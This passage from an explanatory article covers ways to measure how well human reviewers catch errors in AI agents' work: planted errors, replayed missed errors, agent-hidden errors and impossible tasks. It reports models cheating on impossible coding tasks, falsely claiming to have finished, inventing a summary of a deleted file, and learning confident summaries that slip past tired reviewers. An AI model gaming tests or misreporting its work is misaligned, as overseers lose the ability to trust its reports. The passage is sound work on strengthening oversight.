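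Mitchell and colleagues describe how tired reviewers could make this worse. If a company treats approvals as evidence of good work and trains its agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Planted errors could help the company decide whose approvals are reliable enough to use. It must keep the planted items out of the training data, because otherwise training would reward the errors that reviewers missed.

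The argument about training is so far a prediction, and nobody has measured how much training affects what reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues say that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch. The problem should also be smaller where developers train a model on something other than human approval, such as whether its code passes automated tests. Even there, the errors that survive are likely to be ones the tests don't cover.

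Some kinds of error are difficult to plant because nobody has a reliable answer key. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another model is scheming. Experts may disagree, and even when they agree, they may be wrong. Reid and colleagues contrast software, where programs can check much of the output, with law, where checking takes a qualified practitioner. A tester can still plant a false citation in a legal memo, but a subtle misjudgement is much harder to plant and mark.

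Individually correct pieces of research can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, they provide much less reassurance than they seem to. Planting a wrong number in one of the papers would not show whether reviewers notice the shared assumption. A better test would be to give reviewers a set of reports that all depend on one faulty data set and see whether they lower their confidence in the overall conclusion.

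### Test items closer to real AI errors

Replaying past errors is the simplest way to make the test more realistic. The tester takes an agent's transcript that passed review but later turned out to contain a serious error, removes anything learned since the review, and puts the transcript back into the queue. The error is real, and at least one reviewer has already missed it. The tester also knows what the error is, although someone should check that the original reviewer had enough information to find it.

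Reid and colleagues suggest replaying near misses, which are more common than escaped errors. But somebody caught each near miss in time, so these errors may be easier to spot. Staff may also remember a well-known incident, as programmers may remember old bugs.

AI models can also write the errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in research papers, while another team looks for them with AI assistance. The exercise would record which types of error get through and which review methods work best. Errors that a model hides on request may differ from those it makes by accident, as Sonwane and colleagues found with software bugs.

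A tester can give an agent an impossible task and collect the errors it makes, instead of planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking an agent to summarise a file that the tester has deleted, to see whether it reports that the file is missing. If the agent invents a summary, the tester can show it to a human reviewer, already knowing the correct answer. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of cases on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 percent. This method mainly produces false claims of success, so it can't replace the others.

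For research, a tester could use questions that people have already answered. Bowkis and colleagues suggest completed projects whose results appeared too late to be in a model's training data. An agent works on the same question, and reviewers who don't know the published result check its work. Comparing the agent's conclusion with the published result helps the tester recognise errors. This would test reviewers on an AI model's own mistakes of judgement, which are the hardest kind for people to plant. The published result may occasionally be wrong, so an expert should examine any disagreement before the tester marks it as the agent's error.

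None of these methods covers errors that nobody has ever recognised, so it is safest to treat the catch rate for planted errors as a probable upper limit on the rate for real ones. Pistillo and colleagues also expect such tests to overstate detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. But a tester who deliberately plants very hard errors could get a catch rate below the real one. A pilot with known real errors can show whether this has happened.

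A low score on planted errors is more informative than a high one. If reviewers catch only half of a set of ordinary planted errors, they are unlikely to do better with unfamiliar ones, so the company has good reason to change its review process before giving the agents more freedom. If they catch 95 percent, the company still doesn't know how they would do with errors that its testers haven't thought of.
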